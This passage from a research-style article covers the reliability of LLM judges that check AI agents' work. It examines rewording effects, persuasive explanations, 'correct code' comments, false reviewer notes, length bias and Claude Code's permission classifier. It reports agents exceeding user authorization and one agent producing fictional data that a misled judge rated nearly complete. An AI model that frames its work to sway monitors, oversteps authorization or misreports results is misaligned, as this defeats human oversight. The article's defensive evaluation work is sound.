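The researchers conclude that the task format had a larger effect than any rewriting of the posts. However, they measured the two effects on different mixes of cases. The format test used equal numbers of posts from four verdict categories, while in the full set 56% of original verdicts blamed the other party, which was by far the most stable verdict. The format test therefore had a larger share of posts whose verdicts change easily. Its results still show that an evaluator should choose the judge's format before testing the wording,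 since a judge that passes in one format may fail in another.

Four models built to reason at length, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the same 1,200 posts.

### Results for newer models

All of these models are now old, and models from 2026 have done better in tests. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, gave models posts from the same forum in the first and third person. Each pair scored 1 if the model blamed the poster more in the third-person version, 0 if it blamed the poster less, and 0.5 if the blame stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, so they showed almost no overall tendency to side with a first-person narrator.

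This average measures the net shift in blame, not the flip rate. If a is the share of posts with more blame in the third person and b is the share with less, the score is 0.5 + (a − b)/2. A score of 0.47 means that b exceeds a by 6 percentage points. A model that never changed its verdict would score 0.50, and so would one that assigned more blame in 20% of posts and less in another 20%.

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, counted changed verdicts directly but used only ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and two Chinese models each gave the same verdict on both versions in nine or ten of the pairs. When models judged identical text more than once, their verdicts differed on up to 7 of 100 scenarios, so one changed verdict in ten pairs is no evidence that paraphrasing had an effect.

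Two other tests did find differences between first-person and third-person tellings, though neither had models judge an agent's method. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models interpreting ambiguous social situations sided with the narrator in 13 of 36 first-person tellings and 7 of 36 third-person ones, a gap that could be chance. *ABHBench* (2026) had models choose what to do as an android in a scenario, and rewriting the scenario in the third person changed their choices.

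The test by Weng and colleagues is the closest to judging agents, because their judges read agent records and decided whether the behavior was safe. They ran each case three times under the original policy to measure the noise, then subtracted it from the share of verdicts that flipped under equivalent rewrites. For four smaller models, the average excess ranged from 1.1 points for GPT-5.4-mini to 7.6 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini would have looked much worse without the subtraction, since 7–9% of its verdicts flipped but its noise floor was 6.8%.

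Small changes in structure sometimes had larger effects. Moving the exceptions from the middle of the policy to a separate section at the front produced an excess of 9.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. In one case, an agent had correctly refused an illegal request, but a judge consistently rated its behavior unsafe. After the move, the judge rated it safe, although the exception was irrelevant to the case.

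GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, flipped no more often under rewrites than on repeats. The researchers still rate it as fragile, partly because 31% of its flips were on clear cases under equivalent policies. But they did not subtract noise from that share, and given the similar rates, those flips are more likely random variation than a response to wording.

Weng and colleagues also tested responsiveness by replacing a strict policy with a lenient one. GPT-5.6 Sol changed 118 of 200 verdicts, all from unsafe to safe. Its steadiness under equivalent policies therefore did not come from ignoring the policy.

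### RAND's tests of paraphrase and layout

An evaluator can automate much of this work. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from the research organization RAND that generates variants and runs judges on them. Its layout tests add or remove blank lines, insert extra spaces or indent lines without changing a word. Other tests paraphrase the text or submit identical copies to measure noise.

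The researchers tried the tool on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, using student essays (Persuade) and two sets of model answers to harmful requests (HarmBench and FORTRESS). The table gives the average share of verdicts that matched the expected label.

| Benchmark | Identical copies | Paraphrase | Three layout tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 37.5% | 60.0% | 35.0%, 52.5%, 40.0% |
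| HarmBench | 68.2% | 71.7% | 61.7%, 55.0%, 50.0% |
| FORTRESS | 83.3% | 57.5% | 72.5%, 82.5%, 80.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes generally did more harm than paraphrasing, except on FORTRESS. Comparison with the identical copies supports this only for HarmBench, where all three layout tests scored lower than the copies and the paraphrases did not. On Persuade, two of the three layout tests scored higher than the copies, so there is no clear sign that layout did harm. Judges graded the Persuade essays from 1 to 6 and often missed the expected grade even when nothing had changed. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing lowered the score by about 26 points.

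The researchers also drew only ten items from each of these benchmarks, so a single verdict moves a judge's score by 10 points. The scores measure accuracy rather than whether the verdict changes with the wording, so a judge that gives the same wrong answer to both versions still loses points.

Automatically generated variants can also be invalid. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), who present a competing tool in *SANE*, ran RAND's tool without its optional human review, and GPT-5.2 rated only about 61% of the resulting test cases valid. Some failed because the variant didn't make the intended change, and others because the test didn't suit what the judge was measuring. For example, layout should not affect whether a summary is accurate or whether a principal approves of moving 40 tests, but it can affect whether a text looks professional.

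RAND's tool also edits agent records, but the edits change what the agent did, so they test responsiveness. One test inserts a violation into each of 16 records, and the other corrects the agent's behavior. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each gave the expected verdict on 14 of the 16 records with violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 did on 11. On the corrected records, Gemini was right on 12 and the others on 15 each. People had to revise 14 of the 16 inserted violations before the researchers could use them, so automatic editing still needed close supervision.

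### Reversing the question

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested the effect of negation on 16 models. Each model read 14 dilemmas and agreed or disagreed with a proposal such as "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". The researchers counted either agreeing with the first or disagreeing with the second as support for the robbery, so a consistent model would show the same level of support under both wordings.

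Across all the dilemmas, measured support among four small open models rose from 24% to 77% when the wording changed from "should" to "should not". Support rose from 25% to 34% among eight US commercial models and fell from 37% to 21% among four Chinese models. The shift could be much larger in a single dilemma. When a father considers robbery to pay for his daughter's surgery, support among the US models went from 40% to 98%.

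The small models mostly disagreed with whatever they read. They agreed with the proposal 24% of the time when it said "should" and 23% of the time when it said "should not". Disagreeing with "should not" counts as support for the action, which is how the models reached 77% support under that wording. That figure probably reflects a form of the yes-or-no answer bias that people also show, rather than mass approval of wrongdoing.

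Two annotators read 198 responses, and their coding confirmed that the scoring exaggerated support. Of the 102 responses that the scoring counted as support for the action, 39 (38%) did not support it, and in 25 of those the model's reasoning opposed the action. The models had to choose an answer before explaining it, which may have contributed to these contradictions. When the researchers tried to replace the annotators with GPT-4o-mini, it never used the categories for uncertainty or refusal.

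For a disclosure judge, the evaluator should therefore ask both "Would the principal approve?" and "Would the principal reject?" and read the judge's reasons wherever the answers conflict. The judge also needs a "cannot tell" option. Without one, it may answer "no" to both questions because it is unsure, and the scoring would record this as a flip.

### When a change of narrator carries information

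A judge may have a good reason to give different verdicts on first- and third-person accounts. Someone who describes their own quarrel has an interest in the outcome, so a careful reader will discount what they say, while a third-person account may seem to come from a neutral observer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that their point-of-view rewrites can alter implied agency, intent and social distance, which may all be morally relevant.

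Their results also suggest that switching to the third person was not the main cause of the flips. The rewrite that stayed in the first person flipped 21.3% of verdicts, and the third-person rewrite flipped 27.3%, so only the difference of 6 percentage points can be attributed to the switch. The rest may come from removing the forum's slang, adding a new closing question or using different evaluation prompts, which the researchers adapted to each format.

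The objection has some merit for agents too. "I moved 40 slow tests" suggests that the agent disclosed the change itself, and a principal might trust it more for doing so. But the disclosure test is about the method. Who told the principal matters for a separate question, whether to trust the agent's reports.

An evaluator can remove most of the ambiguity by stating the source in every version. For example, both accounts of the 40 tests could begin with "The agent wrote this account, and a reviewer checked it against the record." If the flips disappear, they probably came from the judge's inferences about the source. If they remain, the wording itself is causing them, and the evaluator can count them as bias.

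This remedy doesn't work for a variant that adds a fact about the method or the person. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", a persuasive cue in the Reddit study, reveals a pattern of behavior, so a changed verdict may be correct. Other variants are harder to classify. Many readers would disagree with Hwang and colleagues that "a post with harmful ideology" and "a contested idea raising an open debate" are the same facts seen through different values. To settle such cases, the evaluator can give each version to a different person and ask them to list the facts in it. If the lists differ on anything material, the pair belongs in the test of responsiveness.

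## Choosing what the judge reads besides the record

An evaluator also chooses how much the judge reads, and the input often contains more than the record. Agents comment on their work as they go, so a run's log usually mixes commands and results with the agent's explanations. The judge's prompt may also include a note from an earlier reviewer, such as a colleague or a cheaper model that screened the run.

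Explanations and notes can contain relevant facts. The agent that moved the 40 slow tests might explain that the team's guide recommends a weekly schedule for them, and a reviewer might point out that three of them cover payments. But explanations and notes can also contain a ready-made conclusion, such as "this is a standard way to organize tests" or "already reviewed, looks fine". The evaluator wants the judge to use the facts without simply adopting the conclusion.

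### How explanations change verdicts

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, kept the answer fixed and changed only the accompanying explanation. They tested 14 models that read both images and text. Each judge saw an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question about it and a proposed answer. It rated the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The judge could check the answer against the image, much as a judge of agents can check an explanation against the record.

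The main test used 180 answers from GPT-5.4 mini, 84 of them correct and 96 wrong. The judges saw each answer alone and with several kinds of explanation. One was a plain justification of 80 to 100 words, and another was the reasoning the model had produced with its answer. The researchers also had the model write arguments using 41 persuasion techniques, such as compliments, threats and appeals to experts.

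| Explanation | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| Reasoning produced with the answer | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 70.1% | 87.4% |

Deliberate persuasion swayed the judges no more than a plain justification did. Three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each technique produced, and the ratings did not correlate with the technique's effect on the judges. An evaluator therefore can't make an agent's explanation harmless by deleting the boasts and leaving a sober argument.

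The explanation's effect depended on whether it supported the particular answer. Judges were slightly more likely to reject an answer when the explanation was generic filler about examining the image carefully, and much more likely to reject it when the reasoning was taken from a different question.

The explanations also changed confident verdicts. When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted the same answer 36–39% of the time after reading a plausible explanation, compared with 10% after reading filler. On a separate set of easy questions, the judges could answer 93% correctly by themselves, but persuasive explanations still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

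The effect of the explanations varied widely across models. The eight open models rejected wrong answers less often when they read the explanations, by about 20 percentage points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgments hardly changed. GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when it read the explanations, although it became more accepting on a second dataset. Cai and colleagues ran the judges with as little reasoning as each provider allowed, which might have made them easier to sway. But explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when the researchers asked the judges to reason first.

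### Leniency and the ability to tell good from bad

The judges accepted more correct answers and more wrong ones. They could have become more lenient, or worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology for analyzing yes-or-no decisions, measures these two changes separately.

In the disclosure test, the theory assumes the judge forms an impression of how acceptable each method is. The impressions of acceptable and unacceptable methods form two overlapping bell curves, and the judge approves every method above a cutoff. Discriminability (d′) is the distance between the curves' centers in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the cutoff's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative criterion means the judge leans toward approval.

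An evaluator can calculate both from two approval rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of acceptable methods that the judge approves, and F is the share of unacceptable methods that it approves. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Suppose a judge reads records without explanations and approves 80% of acceptable methods and 20% of unacceptable ones. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, d′ is 1.68 and c is 0. The evaluator then adds the agents' explanations, and the judge approves 90% of acceptable methods and 34% of unacceptable ones. The z values are now 1.28 and −0.41, so d′ is 1.69 and c is −0.43. The judge distinguishes acceptable methods from unacceptable ones as well as before, but is more lenient toward both.

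If the explanations had helped the judge tell the difference, false approvals would have fallen as correct approvals rose. With a correct-approval rate of 90% and a false-approval rate of 10%, for example, d′ would be 2.56 and c would still be 0.

Accuracy alone can hide a change in leniency, especially when unacceptable methods are rare. In this example, the judge reviews 900 acceptable and 100 unacceptable methods. When it also reads explanations, its accuracy rises from 80% to 87.6%, but its false approvals rise from 20 to 34.

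The results from Cai and colleagues follow the same pattern. On average, explanations moved the criterion toward acceptance by 0.39 to 0.45. Discriminability rose by 0.04 to 0.09, which could be chance. Overall accuracy fell from 58.3% by less than 2 percentage points, although the judges accepted 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points more of the wrong answers. These judges were weak even without explanations, when their average rates give a d′ of only about 0.5. A judge that is better at the task might respond differently.

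If agents' explanations only make the judge more lenient, an evaluator can compensate by requiring a higher score for approval, provided every case comes with a similar explanation. If some agents explain themselves and others don't, a single threshold will be too lenient toward the first group or too strict toward the second. A higher threshold also can't restore lost discriminability, the judge's ability to tell good behavior from bad, so the evaluator needs to know whether leniency or discriminability has changed.

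Cai and colleagues instead told judges to be conservative about accepting answers, which raised the rejection of wrong answers by a quarter on average, compared with explanations alone. The effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 points for Gemma 3 12B to a loss of 1 point for InternVL3.5 8B, so an evaluator has to test the instruction on the judge that will use it.

### Comments inside the work

An agent can also explain itself inside the files it produces. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this with human-written solutions to beginners' programming problems. They collected 200 problems in each of five programming languages, each with one correct and one wrong solution, then added comments or made other changes that did not affect how the code worked.

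One addition was the comment "correct code". The table shows how it changed the verdicts on the Python programs. Discriminability and the criterion were calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Correct programs approved | Wrong programs approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 92.2% | 36.9% → 49.0% | 1.36 → 1.44 | −0.34 → −0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 88.1% | 36.5% → 48.2% | 1.18 → 1.23 | −0.24 → −0.57 |
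| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% → 82.8% | 19.3% → 34.7% | 1.23 → 1.34 | 0.25 → −0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% → 83.3% | 16.5% → 41.9% | 0.95 → 1.17 | 0.50 → −0.38 |

All four judges became more lenient without becoming worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones. The comment gives no reason for its claim, so even a bare assertion can influence a judge. In the Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, by contrast, narrators who defended themselves received slightly more blame. The rewrites in that study often also removed signs of remorse, which a comment in a program does not.

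Other comments made the judges stricter. When a comment misdescribed the program's task, GPT-4o's approval of correct Python programs fell from 84.7% to 60.5%, and its approval of wrong ones fell from 36.9% to 17.5%. Comments suggesting a beginner had written the code usually lowered approval too, but comments crediting an expert had a weaker and less consistent effect.

Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging, which greatly reduced the effect of comments that misdescribed the task. But the comment "correct code" still raised approval of correct programs by 8.1 points and of wrong ones by 6.7. With test cases, average accuracy on the unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. All of these judges are now old, so the effects may differ in size on current models. The experiment still shows that deleting an agent's messages can leave some of its commentary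 in the code.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that rewriting only the stated reasoning of web-browsing agents made judges more likely to count failed tasks as successes.

### Leaving out the agent's prose

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from one judge in everyday use. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user for permission before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic was concerned that they had stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, a model called the classifier decides whether to allow an action, instead of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design.

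The classifier checks whether the user authorized the action. This is stricter than the disclosure test, because anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, even if the user might be delighted by it.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands it issues, but not the agent's messages, the descriptions attached to the commands or the commands' output. Anthropic removes the agent's prose because the agent could use it to argue for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. Anthropic removes the output mainly for security.

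Anthropic compared three versions of the input:

- With the agent's messages and the command output included, the classifier did worse on a set of actions that went beyond what users had authorized.
- With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.
- With user messages and tool calls, it kept the user's request as a reference point. Anthropic chose this version.

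Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons. The first version added the agent's prose and the command output at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much harm the prose did. Anthropic suggests that a shorter log is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model reads the same input again and reasons before deciding. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones, which went too far in trying to help. Together, the two stages blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' work but missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions.

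The second stage makes the classifier more lenient but also improves discriminability. The published rates give a d′ of about 2.9 for the filter and 3.6 for both stages, while the criterion moves from about 0.1 to −0.8. The figures for misses are imprecise because 17% of 52 actions is only about nine, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the saved history of the code. Removing the agent's prose stops the agent from arguing that the user agreed, but the judge still has to determine what the user authorized.

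Removing the output also removes useful evidence. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent found in a search from one it made up. The missing evidence would matter more for the disclosure test because, in the test-suite example, the output might be the only place where the names of the payment tests appear.

Auto mode would probably not have judged the move of the 40 tests, because it allows edits to files inside the project without running the classifier on them. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the scope or risk was not. It found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because of these unchecked edits.

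Anthropic has since given the classifier more facts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier now checks whether code is going to a public or private destination. It also sees the state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work. An evaluator can likewise add facts from the environment without including the agent's argument.

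### Notes from earlier reviewers

Removing the agent's prose still leaves any notes from earlier reviewers. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether such a note can sway a judge that can check the facts itself. Their judges read the agent's full log and, depending on the task, could run code, query databases, inspect files or search the web. The researchers had an independent answer for each run, such as an automated test result.

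Each of four judges assessed about 980 runs from five datasets. A judge first read each run three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a note contradicting this verdict and had the judge read the run three more times. The note attributed its conclusion to a domain expert who had reviewed the run and was confident that the agent had met all the requirements, or had failed to meet some.

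The table shows the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the judge read a false note. The average gives each dataset equal weight.

| Judge | Databases | Files | Web research | Terminal tasks | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 40% | 36% | 39% | 37% | 40% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 57% | 14% | 33% | 12% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% | 29% | 6% | 14% | 36% | 27% |
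| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 10% | 27% | 18% | 3% | 17% |

Some of these figures come from small samples. Qwen's 77% on database tasks, for example, is 36 of 47 verdicts. Sonnet's rates on terminal and coding tasks may be low partly because it was judging work done by another copy of Sonnet.

Without notes, Opus was the most accurate of the four judges, which scored between 70.5% and 76.3%. False notes would have lowered its accuracy to 47.0%, the lowest of the four. Notes that contradicted a wrong verdict were true, and some of them corrected the judge's mistake. When Brown and colleagues counted these corrections too, Opus still fell to 62.3%, while Sonnet stayed at about 75%. A judge's accuracy without notes therefore does not show how far it will defer to them.

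The researchers didn't subtract the rate at which verdicts change by chance. They also started from correct verdicts, so any random change counted as harm. Majority voting reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The problem matters most for a weaker note, in which a reviewer admitted to only skimming the run. An average of 11% of correct verdicts were overturned with that note, and some of those changes may have been random. Chance is less likely to explain the 31% average with the confident note, which was measured the same way.

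### What makes a note influential

To find out which features of a note mattered, Brown and colleagues asked Sonnet to mark each of seven or nine kinds of error as present or absent in failed runs. They then measured what share of the errors it had left unmarked were marked as present when it read a note naming them all. For example, if Sonnet marked two of seven errors without the note and five with it, it had marked three of the remaining five, an effect of 60%.

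| Feature | Version of the note | Remaining errors marked |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | States that the errors are present | 65.2% |
| | Says that someone should verify them | 21.6% |
| Source | Domain expert | 79.8% |
| | Reviewer | 68.5% |
| | No source | 61.9% |
| | Automated checker | 53.5% |
| | Earlier language-model judge | 38.1% |
| Confidence | "Definitely" | 62.4% |
| | "Likely" | 40.9% |
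| | "Appearing to" | 35.3% |
| | "Possibly" | 21.9% |
| Placement | Judge's standing instructions | 77.2% |
| | User message after the agent's log | 65.6% |
| | One message in the agent's voice | 43.2% |

The judge responded most when its standing instructions included a confident statement from an expert. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as unrelated text of equal length. Repeating the note in 25 of the agent's messages had no more effect than including it once. These percentages measure changes rather than mistakes, because the researchers had no independent record of which errors each run contained.

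Given these results, an evaluator passing information from one reviewer to the next can say what to check instead of stating a conclusion. "Check which tests no longer run every night" directs the judge to the same issue as "The expert found that the agent weakened the test suite", with less pressure toward a verdict. A warning from a cheap screening model needs the same care, since even a note from an earlier language-model judge had a substantial effect.

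Notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success on four of the five datasets, including database tasks (61% against 34%) and web research (53% against 14%). The exception was coding, where the rates were 21% and 36%. Brown and colleagues suggest that the coding logs often contained passing tests, which may have made it harder to convince the judge that the work had failed. For a disclosure judge, unfounded complaints in a note would produce false blocks, and unfounded praise would produce false approvals.

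### How judges came to agree with a false note

Brown and colleagues compared each changed verdict with the same judge's work on the run without a note. They had three models sort the changes into these categories:

- In over-trust, the judge gathered enough evidence for the right verdict, then deferred to the note.
- In hallucination, the judge invented a fact or requirement to justify the new verdict.
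- In under-investigation, the judge searched less thoroughly and stopped when something seemed to support the note.

In one database task, the judge trusted the expert's report too much. The agent had to transfer 200 customer records, and the judge confirmed that all 200 were in place and correctly filled in. It still marked the run as failed because the expert had reported failure.

In a file-sorting task, the judge also found that the work was correct, but decided without evidence that the official checker would look in another folder. When the judge investigated too little, it could favor bad work. One agent had to analyze a company's real salary data but created a table of 12 fictional employees instead. Without a note saying that an expert had approved the work, the judge compared this table with the 240,124 current salary records and rated the task 25% complete. With the note, it never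 queried the real records and rated the task 95% complete.

Over-trust accounted for 75% of the harmful changes by Opus and 67% of those by Sonnet, while the two open models' failures were spread more evenly. Three human annotators checked part of this analysis by labeling 97 of the changes. Their majority labels were 73% over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% hallucination. The models' labels matched these 74% of the time, but the models labeled 26 changes as hallucination, compared with the annotators' nine. Over-trust is therefore probably even more common than it appears in the models' labels.

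This affects the choice of remedy, because asking for more investigation won't help a judge that has already found the right answer. Both Claude judges changed more correct verdicts on runs where they took more steps, though the correlations were weak (0.21 and 0.23). The extra steps may not have caused the changes, since difficult runs may both need more steps and leave more room for doubt.

### Partial remedies

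Brown and colleagues tried four remedies with Sonnet. The most effective was a single instruction warning that any earlier review might be unreliable and telling the judge to reach its own conclusion. This instruction cut the share of correct verdicts that became wrong from 18% to 5%. A longer set of rules drawn from the judge's past work cut it to 8%. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each requirement and checking failing verdicts a second time each lowered it only to 16%.

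The warning also made the judge ignore useful notes. True notes corrected 30% of the judge's mistakes without the warning but only 12% with it. Across the four judges, only about a third of the corrections came from a new and decisive check, such as finding an archived copy of a blocked web page. In the rest, the judge reinterpreted evidence it already had or happened to defer to a correct note. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would receive, so it may work less well against other influences.

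As a precaution, the evaluator can have the judge give its first verdict from the record alone. If a reviewer has left a note, the evaluator can then extract its factual claims and ask the judge to check each one. If the verdict changes because the judge found the payment tests, a person can verify that reason. If it changes only because the reviewer disapproved, the evaluator should keep the first verdict or send the case to a person.

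### Who should write the description

The disclosure test requires a description of what the agent did, because it is based on how the principal would react if told plainly. If the evaluator removes the agent's account, the description has to come from another source, and whoever writes it also chooses which facts to include and how to word them. The main options are a fixed template, a description by another model or person, and the bare record.

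A fixed template uses the same fields for every case. For the test suite, it might produce:

- **Request:** get the nightly test suite under ten minutes
- **Change:** 40 tests moved from the nightly schedule to a weekly one
- **Result:** the nightly suite takes eight minutes
- **Checks that run less often:** 40 tests
- **Not examined:** what those tests cover

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system that reports the effects of each proposed command to a judge of coding agents. It runs the command in an isolated environment and logs what happens. A program then reduces the log to changed files, attempted network connections, visible output and access to passwords or other protected data. In one case, this cut 165 kilobytes to 3.4. The report also counts the events it leaves out, which indicates how complete it is.

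The judge reads this report along with the user's request, the earlier steps and the command. If it approves, the system keeps the changes. Otherwise, the system restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

The researchers tested the system on 102 dangerous tasks, in which an ordinary command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a judge that read only the request and command could not tell them apart. With reports of observed effects, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems, and the judge blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. Reports of predicted effects also reduced harm but did not reduce false blocks.

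These results show the value of telling a judge what happened. They don't show that a template makes verdicts steadier, because the existing systems gave their judges fewer facts as well as different wording. Templates also leave out any fact that has no field. A program can count the tests that moved, for example, but it won't report that three of them protect payments unless the template includes a field for that. Field names matter too, since "checks removed" sounds worse than "checks that run less often".

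A person or a separate model can act as a neutral describer, reading the record and writing a plain account of it for the principal. The describer can notice facts that no template anticipated. It should not see the agent's explanation, earlier verdicts or reviewers' notes, because it might repeat their conclusions in its own words. Even without them, its wording may vary, with "moved" in one account and "dropped" in another.

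The evaluator can measure this variation by having the describer write several accounts of the same record and comparing the judge's approval rates across them. Counting only disagreements can understate the effect, as it does with reworded descriptions.

A judge given only the record still has to work out, in its own words, what the agent did and how the principal would take it. That description is part of the judge's reasoning, where the evaluator may not be able to inspect it. The record can also contain the agent's framing in file names, code comments and commit messages. For example, an agent might name its new schedule "thorough-weekly-checks", which describes it favorably. In a long record, the judge may also miss the three tests that matter.

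The options can be combined. A program can fill in the template with facts from the record, and a separate describer can add any other fact that might change the principal's mind, citing the relevant line. The judge reads both and can open the record to check them. The describer can also include a useful claim from the agent's explanation, such as that the team's guide recommends a weekly schedule, once someone has confirmed it. The principal can review the template's fields once, before any cases arrive, which is much easier than approving the wording of every description.

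An evaluator can choose between these inputs by testing the judge with each one on the same cases, where the principal's verdicts are already known. If the judge's d′ is lower with the template than with the full record, the template is probably leaving out facts the judge needs. If d′ stays the same and only the criterion moves, the template has made the judge stricter or more lenient, and a new threshold may be enough to correct the shift.

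## Separating length from fuller disclosure

A describer who adds every material fact to an account also makes it longer. This makes it harder to test for verbosity bias, a tendency to favor longer text even when the extra words add nothing useful. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of the bias in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* and found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did.

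An evaluator can correct for length in many judging tasks, but in the disclosure test that correction could penalize honesty, because an agent that mentions the payment tests writes a longer description than one that leaves them out. If a judge gives the two descriptions different verdicts, it may be responding to the mention of the payment tests or only to the number of words.

The same problem affects research on ordinary answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2024 analysis in which Hu and colleagues concluded that longer answers win comparisons mainly because they contain more information. Some apparent verbosity bias may therefore be a reasonable response to that extra information.

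### Four versions of one description

An evaluator can separate the two effects by changing length and facts independently. Suppose the judge's instructions already say that the team releases a new version every morning. The judge then reads these four versions in separate sessions:

| Version | What the judge reads | If length drives the verdict | If facts drive the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (21 words) | "I moved 40 slow tests from the nightly run to a weekly run. The nightly suite now finishes in eight minutes." | Starting point | Starting point |
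| Padded (33 words) | The plain version, then "This means that the nightly suite now takes eight minutes to run." | More approval | No change |
| Fact added (33 words) | The plain version, then "Three of these 40 tests are the only ones that cover payments." | More approval, as with padding | Less approval |
| Fact removed (8 words) | "The nightly suite now finishes in eight minutes." | Less approval | More approval, or "cannot tell" |

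The table assumes that the length-driven judge favors long descriptions. A judge that favors short ones would approve less often when the payment fact is added and more often when the move is removed, as would a judge that responds to facts. Only the padded version would distinguish the two, because the judge that favors short descriptions would approve that version less often too.

Adding an unfavorable fact to a description helps distinguish a judge that responds to facts from one that favors length, because the first would lower its approval and the second would raise it. A favorable fact, such as "The team's guide recommends a weekly schedule for slow tests," would raise approval from both.

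Suppose a judge reads three versions of each of 200 methods. It approves 70% of the plain versions, 50% of those with an unfavorable fact added and 76% of those padded to the same length as the added fact. The fact itself lowered approval by 26 percentage points, which is the difference between the two longer versions. Comparing with the plain version would give only 20 points, because the extra length raised approval by 6.

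Other researchers have used the same principle in pairwise judging. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs long correct answers with short wrong ones, and short correct answers with long wrong ones. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to calculate a length bias score, which is a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge with accuracies of 90% and 70% in those two cases has a length bias of 20 percentage points.

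### Writing the padding

Padding should repeat what the description already contains. "I checked the change carefully" would be a new claim, and a judge could reasonably give it weight. Borisov and colleagues define a "minimal sufficient answer" as the shortest response that is still correct, clear and sufficient. For the disclosure test, the equivalent is the shortest description that contains every fact on the evaluator's list, and any further text that adds no fact is padding.

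Padding a text changes more than its length, even when the padding only repeats what is already there. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) warns that expanding a text can also alter its fluency and style. An evaluator can pad the same case in several ways and check whether each has the same effect on the judge.

*OffsetBias* (2024) found that length began to influence one judge once the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one. The padded description in the table is only about 1.6 times as long as the plain one, so finding no effect with it would be weak evidence that length doesn't influence the judge. The evaluator should also try versions two and four times as long as the plain one.

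### Padded and shortened answers

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran a paired test of this kind on five judges, which chose the better of two answers or called a tie. In 50 expansion pairs, a model added elaboration but no new facts to a short answer, raising the average length from 64 to 178 words. In 25 truncation pairs, a program cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer answer was more complete.

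The expansion score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Ties count toward neither share. For example, a judge that preferred the longer answer in 36 of 50 pairs and the shorter one in 14 would score +0.44. The truncation score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the complete answer. The last column uses the expansion formula to compare answers in Markdown, with headings, bullets and bold type, with the same content in plain prose.

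| Judge | Preference for longer answer | Chose the complete answer | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
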